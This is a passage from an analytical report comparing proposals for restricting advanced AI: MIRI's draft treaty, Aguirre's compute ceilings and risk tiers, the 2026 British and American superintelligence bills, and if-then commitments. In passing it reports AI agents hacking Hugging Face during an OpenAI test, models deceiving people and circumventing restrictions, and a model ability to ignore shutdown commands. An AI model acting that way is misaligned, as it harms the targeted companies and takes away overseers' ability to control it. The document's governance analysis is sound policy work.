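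This change matters most for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. In the earlier version, a majority of the fifteen could order one. Under the November draft both council members must agree, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country monitor the other with its own satellites and intelligence agencies, and by giving both of them everything the technical agency learns. Spying might well uncover a secret data centre, but it is less likely to settle a dispute about what the chips inside are doing, because that requires an on-site inspection.

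The vetoes also make the rules hard to loosen or tighten. Neither government could weaken the cap alone to please its own companies, which the drafters count as an advantage. But if new evidence showed that the cap was too high, either government could stop an emergency cut from becoming permanent.

Other countries would join partly for access to hardware. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial. This would give a country such as Brazil or India a practical reason to sign, which ControlAI's proposal to the White House did not offer.

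### Why limit computation, and why so soon

Besides the difficulty of predicting capabilities before training, Scher and colleagues give another reason for limiting computation: a numerical limit avoids arguments about what words mean. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a threshold that a test either exceeded or didn't. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because kilotons measure the explosion itself, which is what the two countries wanted to limit, while FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough indication of what it can do. The draft allows for this by letting the technical agency test approved models and adjust the thresholds.

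The drafters disagree with the many people who would prefer to wait until AI is more obviously dangerous. They argue that a model may be dangerous as soon as it exists. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones. It is much easier to check whether a data centre is training a new model than to check that none of the millions of tasks it runs for customers is helping somebody build a superintelligence. Waiting would also let more chips spread around the world and give governments time to build secret facilities.

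The draft could leave the use of existing models largely unrestricted because, as of August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI companies have since given their models a much larger share of their research. A treaty that still allowed everyone to run any model that predated it might therefore leave in place the automated researchers it was meant to prevent. A version for today would probably need rules on use, which the drafters expected to be more intrusive and perhaps unworkable.

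### Objections and replies

The restrictions on research are the most unusual part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it as a practical necessity because AI could keep improving through better algorithms if the treaty limited only computation. They hope to keep the effects outside AI negligible, even if the rules have to be fairly broad within it.

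Secrecy about dangerous science has precedents. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. But the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing algorithms would affect many more people and would probably revive the constitutional question.

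The restrictions could also slow down the research that the pause is supposed to make time for. A better way to train a model to be honest is a new training method and may also make the model more useful, so the restrictions could cover it. Carlsmith's view that safety research needs real and fairly capable systems supports this concern. In one version of the objection, AI could soon do the safety research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that systems that are good enough may not be trustworthy. They allow that the plan might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. This is a fair argument against relying entirely on automated research, but a less convincing reason to restrict human safety researchers. The draft would be stronger with an explicit exemption for methods that mainly affect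 safety.

Governments might also abuse their new powers. The treaty would gather AI hardware into a limited number of places and have officials monitor training and track scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that these measures could serve an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The drafters also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and conducts extensive surveillance, and suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

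The comparison favours the treaty if superintelligence is close and its builders could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the surveillance would start long before any benefit. The drafters compare their treaty with an unrestrained race, but a government could choose something in between, such as ControlAI's licences, which don't require monitoring researchers' careers. Most of the suggested safeguards are in the commentary. The treaty itself protects whistleblowers and confidential information but gives an ordinary researcher no right of appeal against the division that decides which research to ban.

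The last objection is that the world would lose a great deal of useful technology. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with costs to industry and financial markets and the end of America's lead in AI. But people could keep using existing models, and specialised systems could continue to improve. The drafters decided against destroying the world's AI chips because they wanted to keep the benefits of current AI. They accepted that this would leave much less time to stop a country that broke the treaty. Without chips, such a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence.

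MIRI argues that the size of the risk justifies giving up the benefits that would still be lost. Even a 10% chance of human extinction, it says, is far beyond what regulators accept from the nuclear industry or any other. Few people would dispute that if they believed the figure. Someone who put the risk at one in ten thousand could accept the reasoning and still think a cap below the models of 2025 far too strict, especially since more benefits would be lost each year as the AI people were allowed to use fell further behind what developers could have built.

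## Aguirre's high compute ceiling with risk tiers and liability

Anthony Aguirre would set the compute cap at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's, and use other rules to control most systems below it. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI that they should manage. The main thing to prohibit is a runaway to superintelligence, and this ban needs precise definitions that inspectors can check. Powerful general models already exist and raise many borderline cases, so managing them takes strong regulators.

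Like MIRI, Aguirre bases the prohibition on computation because officials can check it, but he accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to stop AI that could seriously disrupt society.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The plan is also meant to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out multi-step tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A system is strongly general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

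An AI system is easier to control if it lacks autonomy, generality or expert-level ability, because it would need all three to replace people altogether. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold is better than any human, but only at its one task. GPT-4 was general, but it was neither autonomous nor an expert. *Engineering the future*, in *Keep the Future Human*, calls such systems "Tool AI" and compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in careless hands, rather than a pet tiger. A system with two of the three properties is more useful and riskier than a system with one, so its developer has more duties.

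Aguirre thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Medical researchers could work much faster with them, for example, without anyone building an artificial medical researcher. He admits that some cures would arrive later and that this is a real drawback.

One weakness of the classification is that autonomy is easy to add. Programmers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in software that lets it use tools and feeds its output back to it. Since a model counts as autonomous if someone could *easily* make it act alone, few expert-level general models are likely to stay in the two-property group. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* put OpenAI's o3 model in that group. By September 2026, Aguirre's *Statement* was responding to a summer in which AI agents had hacked the company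 Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Agents that can do this probably have all three properties, so the leading commercial models may now have the combination that Aguirre wanted developers to avoid.

### Two ceilings and what counts towards them

Aguirre's plan would limit the total computation behind a model to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which an AI system runs to 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed of about 1,000 H100s. A cluster running at the speed limit would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. No developer had trained a model with that much computation when Aguirre proposed the limit.

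The speed ceiling exists because extra chips can make a finished model more powerful, by running it faster or by running many connected copies. Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s to process text at human speed. The 2024 revision used 10^16 FLOP/s as its example limit, along with 10^26 FLOP for training. Aguirre argues in the essay that people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that runs much faster than they do. Yet the 2025 ceiling is 10,000 times higher than the 2024 limit, enough for at least 10,000 connected copies of GPT-4 working at human speed. It might stop a very large superintelligence project, but it would not keep AI slow enough for people to follow.

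The accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human* are much broader than MIRI's, which count each training run separately. They count any earlier computation if a different result could have changed the model's output. This includes preparing the data, training the model, fine-tuning it, and training any other model that supplied its data. The count goes back only as far as the point where a person made a significant change to the input.

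If a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. That makes it illegal, even though each run is below the ceiling. Because every stage of training adds to the same total, this way of counting would also stop a laboratory from retraining an old model in many small stages, which MIRI's draft seems to allow.

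If a developer trains several models and a person picks the best, the count excludes the computation spent on the rest. A company could make twenty attempts of 9 × 10^26 FLOP each and report only the one it kept, even though its engineers had learned how to train it from the other nineteen.

The rules may also count too much computation. Read strictly, they would add to the total for a model trained on public web pages the computation behind every AI system that wrote some of those pages. A university's small model could then exceed the ceiling even though its own training used little computation. Aguirre wants a standards body, starting with America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write the detailed rules, and it would probably have to exempt AI-written text on public web pages.

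### From an American pause to an international agency

The *Appendixes* give an example of how governments could introduce the ceilings. First, the US government asks companies not to start any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request goes to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips. The government urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.

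Within about a year, an American agency sets up a register of all training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers add controls to their products, and any cluster faster than 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. By default the governor is the company that sells the chips. It can grant small allowances of computation and switch a model off by withholding the next one. It can also check where a chip is by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away.

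The United States then negotiates an agreement with China and any other country that makes advanced chips. They create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Countries that join get technical help, and countries that stay out lose access to the best chips.

In the last stage, the chips report directly to the international agency, and the limits that the agency and its members agree on become law in each country. The agency can lower the ceiling if better algorithms make it too high, or raise it if that seems safe, which Aguirre suggests might require provable guarantees.

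This order lets governments measure computation before they strictly limit it. The 2024 version of Aguirre's plan acknowledges that, by the end of the American stage, the government would have requested a limit but not strongly enforced it. Aguirre expected most companies to comply anyway. That is plausible while the ceiling is above anything they want to build, but much less plausible once a company believes a larger run would put it ahead of its competitors.

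The international stages look distant. At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to the introduction to Aguirre's statement. America could complete the domestic stage alone, though Aguirre points out that developers can usually avoid a local ban by moving.

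### What a developer must show

Below the ceilings, a developer's duties depend on how many of the three properties its system has.

| Risk tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, and independent audits |
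| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing the same limit on risk, and showing that the system is secure, controllable, aligned with human values, hard to misuse and fitted with a permanent kill switch |
| RT-4 | Above either ceiling | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The Future of Life Institute published a stricter version. It requires a mathematical proof that people can control an RT-3 system, including a proof that the system will never resist being turned off. *Keep the Future Human* says that researchers can currently prove such things only for quite short programs and simple properties, though Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove more. Until a developer produces the required proof, the Institute's version amounts to a ban on releasing AGI.

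Approval to train is easier to get than approval to release, since training requires only an acceptable plan. A company could therefore build an AGI legally and then be refused permission to release it. This is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's warning that building a system first and judging its safety afterwards is "a dangerous road", since the owner will want to use the system and others may steal it. A company could also register a model as RT-2 and discover during training that it belongs in RT-3, when it is too late to approve the plan in advance.

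Aguirre's statement of September 2026 is stricter. It calls for licences that require companies to guarantee, before development as well as before release, that they can control their systems. It also calls for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In 2025 Aguirre had suggested a ban on autonomous self-improvement, but only in a footnote. The stricter terms bring the plan closer to ControlAI's, although the statement gives no compute figures.

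The tiers also depend on risk estimates, which nobody yet produces in a standard way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss common tiers. It recommended numerical estimates where possible and systematic qualitative ones elsewhere, and concluded that a complete standard needed further work. An authority could register models straight away, but it would struggle to judge whether a safety case showed that the risk was below the permitted level.

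### Liability in place of permission

New regulation takes time. The European Union's AI Act entered into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. *Keep the Future Human* therefore proposes using liability, the duty to pay for harm, while governments set up the licensing system.

Normally, someone who sues an American company over an accident must show that the company was at fault. Aguirre would make AI with all three properties subject to *strict* liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful. American law already treats explosives and radioactive waste this way. Liability would be *joint and several*, so a victim could claim full damages from any of the companies responsible and leave them to divide the cost. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and in the worst cases could face criminal charges.

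A developer can return to ordinary liability by qualifying for a safe harbour. It must show either that its system is weak, narrow or passive (able to do very little without a person directing it), or that a more capable system is reliably safe and controllable. An agency or an accredited auditor has to approve the safety case. The safe harbour gives companies a reason to limit a system's capability, generality or autonomy, whichever they need least. The maker of a medical diagnosis system, for example, could avoid strict liability by having it advise doctors and never act by itself.

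This replaces part of what a licence does, because a developer still has to produce evidence of safety to get better treatment. But if the evidence is inconclusive, a licensing authority stops the project, whereas a developer that fails to qualify for a safe harbour can continue and risk greater liability. Aguirre would let judges halt clearly dangerous work, but only if somebody brought a case.

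Small systems qualify for a safe harbour on size alone. The threshold must be at most a tenth of the ceilings, so it could be as high as 10^26 FLOP, and the developer only has to supply credible estimates of its computation. The imaginary company's run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would easily qualify. The company would have only ordinary liability even after its model proved able to do AI research on its own. The tiers would still apply, since they have no minimum size. Better algorithms would let more dangerous systems use this safe harbour. It would be safer to deny it to any system known to have all three properties.

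Strict liability also deters too little when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. The threat of prison may make executives more careful, but no court could compensate anyone after human extinction. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and that comprehensive regulation has to take over.

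### The choice between a high ceiling and a low cap

The case for a high ceiling is mostly practical. It would leave existing products alone and affect only a few companies. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take more political will and international coordination than his own plan. ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips, so governments can impose hardware controls through a few suppliers. The closest supervision starts at clusters of about 1,000 H100s, whereas MIRI's draft would require inspections of any cluster with more than 16. Regulators would see how much computation a customer used, but not its data or models.

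The objection to the ceiling is that 10^27 FLOP may be enough to build a catastrophic system. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved at that rate, a system that needed 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would need only about 10^25 in 2030, the level at which reporting begins. The agency that could lower the ceiling doesn't exist until late in the plan. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower cap, and even they warn that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective.

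Aguirre's compute ceiling is high enough to allow almost every system anyone wants to build, leaving only the risk tiers and the fear of liability to stop any of them. Regulators therefore have to judge correctly what individual models can do, whereas a low cap would give some protection even if they misjudged. His plan would be reasonable if the tests for autonomy, generality and intelligence were reliable, but the standards it depends on are unfinished.

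Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported an emerging push to limit how smart a language model may be, after a conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders in Berkeley that October. Limiting capability directly would match the danger more closely than a compute ceiling does, but regulators would need the same unfinished tests to enforce it.

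## The British and American bills of 2026 and the problem of defining what is banned

The two bills introduced in September 2026 rely mainly on descriptions of what an AI system can do. The British bill has no compute cap, and the American bill uses a compute threshold only to decide which projects to pause. The wording of the definitions therefore matters a great deal. Critics of the American bill argue that it would ban AI that people already use.

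### The British bill

ControlAI published a full draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* before Alex Sobel introduced it. The draft's definition of superintelligence, which doesn't mention intelligence, covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

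This threshold is much lower than the one in MIRI's treaty, which requires an ability to destroy humanity. A prosecutor would need to prove that only one of the five verbs applies, and "circumvent" is the least demanding. A hacking system that could shut down the electricity grid and leave the police no way to trace it could arguably circumvent them, though few people would call it a superintelligence.

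The draft also controls three kinds of precursor. One is *resources*, mainly computing power. The Home Secretary would designate the most important suppliers, and those suppliers would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, if they know, what it is for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of using its computers to break the law.

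*Skills* are abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. The draft lists four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into causing harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it independently, with people doing little more than supplying resources or following its instructions. A model that plans and carries out a whole break-in would have the first skill, but one that helps an expert hacker find a flaw would not. Developers would have to take precautions set by the Home Secretary to avoid materially improving these skills. For example, they would have to filter their training data and not use training methods that reward the skills.

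The draft makes it a crime to work towards *accelerants*, which are goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The only one it names is automated AI research, meaning AI that strongly influences the aims, designs or methods of AI research without a person approving them before each important stage. The definition includes the design of AI chips, a use of AI that ControlAI's earlier rule would have allowed.

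The draft divides the work of proof between prosecutors, developers and the Home Secretary.

| Provision | Who must show what |
|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence deliberately | The prosecution must prove what the defendant did and intended. |
| Developing it recklessly | The prosecution must prove recklessness, with help from two presumptions. |
| Working towards automated AI research | The prosecution must prove that the defendant did so intentionally. |
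| Ignoring the precautions | The prosecution must prove the breach, and the developer can offer a reasonable excuse. |
| Individual responsibility for a company's offence | The individual must establish a defence with three parts. |
| Suspension notice | The Home Secretary needs a reasonable belief that a company has broken the rules or probably will, and that its work might contribute to superintelligence. |
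| Emergency direction | The Home Secretary needs a reasonable belief that a skill is at or near a dangerous level, and that the direction is necessary. |
| Setting the precautions | The Home Secretary must explain to Parliament why they are adequate and no stricter than necessary. |

Suppose a company trains a new office assistant and finds that it has become much better at breaking into computer networks. The court would presume that the company's work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company didn't consider this risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped. If the company had also skipped a relevant precaution, the court would find it reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary. Extra precautions would help the company only if they were meant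 to prevent superintelligence, rather than contain it afterwards.

A good purpose is no defence to deliberate development. A security company might train a model to break into its client hospitals' networks so that the hospitals can fix the weaknesses. That could be an attempt to improve a listed skill, which the draft treats as helping to develop superintelligence. The managers could face life imprisonment even if they only wanted to protect the hospitals. An engineer who was also charged would have to show that they hadn't intended to take part in anything that might be illegal, couldn't reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

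The maximum fine for a company would be 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The prohibition would also apply to the government's own laboratories.

Inspectors could test a company's AI without letting the company watch, which would make it harder for the company to prepare its next model for the same tests. The bill's tripwire is the emergency direction, which can halt work at a company that has broken no rule. A direction lasts up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after giving Parliament reasons. A suspension notice has no maximum length. The draft provides no appeal against either order, so a company would probably have to ask a court for judicial review.

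Developers would not need a licence, so the imaginary company could begin its training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP without asking anyone, as long as it took the precautions. But if the model turned out to be able to conduct AI research, the Home Secretary might not be able to issue an emergency direction, because automated research is on the list of forbidden goals and not on the list of skills. A suspension notice would be possible if the company seemed likely to use the model as a researcher. Otherwise the Home Secretary would have to ask Parliament to add research ability to the list of skills. It would be simpler to put it on both lists from the start.

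Unlike ControlAI's earlier brief, the draft allows for accidents. The Home Secretary would have to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter developers from reporting accidents. To benefit, a developer would have to show that it had taken the required measures. But the Act would come into force three months after royal assent, and the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the scheme. For up to three months, a developer could be committing an offence with no protection for reporting it.

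The Home Secretary would also have to seek an international agreement to ban superintelligence, hold a ministerial meeting with other countries at least every six months, and report to Parliament each year. The government would meet the duty to seek an agreement by trying, even if every other country refused. An agreement matters because the Act would not apply to work a company did entirely abroad. The Act could still apply to a model trained in an American data centre if engineers in London did a substantial part of the work.

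### The American bill

When Sanders and Casar first summarised their bill on 3 September, they defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. They introduced the bill on 23 September, apparently with a narrower definition. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. If the bill no longer includes the word "match", a system that only equalled people would be legal.

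The other half of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In an early summary, the sponsors counted overthrowing or "undermining" the US government as a form of disempowerment.

The bill would also ban precursors to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the definition of a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to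 modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and companies could not use one internally.

Work would stop at once on any system trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, the level at which ControlAI's earlier plan requires a training licence. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, as Stan explains, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before any public release.

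The pause would therefore turn into a licensing scheme. No evidence of safety could get a company permission to continue until the pause ended, and then the company would have to persuade the department. This change depends on the government rather than progress in safety research. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked it could fill them quickly and write lenient rules. However, if the precursor ban stayed as broad as its wording suggests, a charter would be of little use to a company whose models could hack or deceive.

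According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to ignore a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A developer could presumably repair a model that had a dangerous ability instead of destroying it. But possessing the model would already be illegal, so the developer would need legal protection during the repairs. It would also be hard to show that the repairs had worked, because the bill bans the capacity to do something dangerous, and training a model to refuse hacking requests doesn't remove its capacity to hack.

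Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves the company. The sponsors compare these punishments with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prosecutors would have to prove that a system had a forbidden characteristic and that the defendant was at least reckless, but not that the system had harmed anyone or was likely to.

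### Whether existing AI is already illegal under the American bill

*Reason* argues that the bill would criminalise current AI for what future AI might do. Whether this is true depends on which part of the bill a prosecutor uses.

The human-performance test is the least clear. The wording of 3 September would probably have covered the leading models of late 2026, which match most people at programming, mathematics and many kinds of written work. It didn't specify whether "human" meant an ordinary adult or an expert in each field. Under the introduced wording, a court might still find that a model beat ordinary adults at most cognitive tasks. The prosecution would find it harder to prove that the model beat experts. At AI companies, for instance, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute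 (AISI) published on 30 November 2026.

No model has come close to showing that it could destroy or disempower humanity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents. That was a serious failure of control, but breaking into one company is far from defeating humanity. If the law kept the summary's reference to undermining the government, it might cover a model that could run an effective disinformation campaign.

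Reason's case is strongest on the precursor ban. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused 60% of it, for example, AI alone made progress 60% faster on the central estimate and 18% faster at the bottom of the range. A court would probably call a 60% increase a great acceleration, but might not say the same of an 18% increase.

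Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

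A prosecutor might not need to argue about speed, because the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" AI research, and Reason points out that no adverb qualifies the word. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. No model is covered if "automate" means doing the whole process without people, but several probably are if it means doing a substantial part.

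The other characteristics are easier to find in existing models. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". An earlier press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their AI hacked other companies. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person when asked to bluff in a game. Whether a model can help design a weapon depends on how much help counts, since a chemistry textbook also provides some. A software agent that rewrites its own instructions might count as modifying its own functions, though a court could decide that only changing the underlying model counts.

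Read literally, the precursor ban would outlaw the leading models of late 2026 and many weaker ones. It also covers possession, so a university that had downloaded one of these models could be breaking the law. A developer that had read METR's findings and the sponsors' statements would find it hard to argue that it hadn't been reckless.

Laws often ban things for what they could do. The police can seize a homemade bomb before it explodes, for example. The more convincing objection is that the list of banned abilities treats very different abilities alike, so a chatbot that can bluff at cards is as illegal as a system that can break into a power station.

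### The answers to the critics

The sponsors accept that current systems are part of the problem. Casar wants Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control" immediately, and he counts some of today's models among them. The sponsors also quote companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind. In the sponsors' view, the bill would hold the companies to these promises.

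Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. The pause does apply only above 10^25 FLOP, but his claim is less convincing for the precursor ban, because a small model can also deceive people. The supervised removal of dangerous capabilities would help a developer of a large model that can hack, but it is hard to see how anyone could remove the capacity to deceive from a system that can hold a conversation.

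Other critics share the sponsors' worries but favour a different remedy. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

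ControlAI's draft avoids some of the difficulty by banning the improvement of dangerous skills rather than their possession. A British company could keep using a model that was already good at hacking, unless the model met the definition of superintelligence, but it could not deliberately train a model to hack better. The draft also excludes a chatbot that bluffs when a user asks it to, because a system must exercise a skill independently to be covered.

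The British bill would still forbid some of the ways leading companies already work. When AI does research under only high-level supervision, people are unlikely to approve its methods before every important stage. A research team in London trying to make AI work this way could be committing an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. ControlAI intends to stop automated research, so this is almost certainly deliberate, but the law would have to specify which stages are important enough to need a person's approval.

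### Three ways to define the banned class

A definition based on human performance requires someone to choose which tasks to test and which people to compare against. Suppose a regulator tests two models on 100 tasks and bans any model that beats experts at more than half of them. The first model beats experts at 51 and is banned, even though most of those are harmless tasks such as translation and tax law. The second is more dangerous because it beats experts at AI research and hacking, but it remains legal because it beats them at only 40 tasks in total.

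The ability to overpower humanity is much closer to what the drafters fear, and banning it would still allow most useful AI. But this ability is as hard to test for as the similar definition in MIRI's treaty, and it depends on more than the model. Thousands of connected copies might defeat a country's security services even if a single copy could not, and a dangerous model might become harmless if the country repaired its computer networks. The British definition would apply somewhat earlier than the American one because serious damage to one country is enough to meet it.

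Regulators can test for precursors now, while there is still time to act, but many precursors are useful. AI that finds weaknesses in software helps people repair it as well as attack it, and making vaccines requires knowledge of how viruses spread. A ban on these abilities would block even models that would only ever have defensive or medical uses. It could also come too late if superintelligence emerged from an ability that nobody had thought to list. To deal with that risk, the British draft lets the Home Secretary add abilities to the list with Parliament's approval.

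A law could reasonably define the permanent ban by the ability to overpower humanity, and treat precursors as reasons to halt work and investigate. An emergency direction based on a mistaken test result can halt a company's work for up to six months before someone has to review it, whereas a criminal conviction based on a disagreement about the word "greatly" could send a researcher to prison for 20 years. Precursors may still justify criminal penalties in the clearest cases, such as ignoring an order to stop, but a law that uses them this way should specify how strong an ability has to be.

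### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. Sobel's is a private member's bill and is unlikely to pass unless the government adopts it. The American bill, S. 5493, is before the Senate. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

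In November 2026 Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and thought it might win some Republican votes. The existing bill uses the term once and, as Reason notes, never defines it. AISI's primer uses it only for the full automation of AI research. A ban based on that definition would leave the models of late 2026 legal, but might leave very little time to act. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds.

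## The view that development should be allowed until a tripwire is crossed

The British and American bills would make some AI development illegal as soon as they took effect. Under the main rival approach, development stays legal, and restrictions begin when a model shows a capability named in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out this approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability.

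Karnofsky's main example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The capability is giving advice on weapons, and the threshold is how much help the model must be able to give. A model that only saved an expert some time would fall below it. The safeguard is that ordinary users must not be able to get such help easily. If the developer can't ensure this, it has to hold the model back, which Karnofsky (2024) described in a follow-up that December as delaying deployment, and development too if necessary. A developer that delays only deployment still has the model on its own computers.

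The imaginary company could have started its training run without permission. If a test then showed that the model could conduct AI research, the company could continue as long as it already had the safeguards its commitment required, such as protection against theft of the model's weights. ControlAI's rules would require the company to stop regardless of its safeguards.

### The case for keeping development legal

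This approach lets people benefit from AI until somebody finds a danger. Dario Amodei (2026) predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would lose a great deal under a ban, but supporters of a ban also accept that delay would postpone such benefits.

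Restrictions would also fall only on models that proved dangerous. Suppose companies start 100 large training runs and three of them produce a model that can advise on weapons. A compute cap below the size of these runs would stop all 100, while a tripwire would stop three, or none if the developers had good enough safeguards. Every developer would have to pay for tests, but that would cost much less than giving up the models. This assumes that the tests find all three dangerous models.

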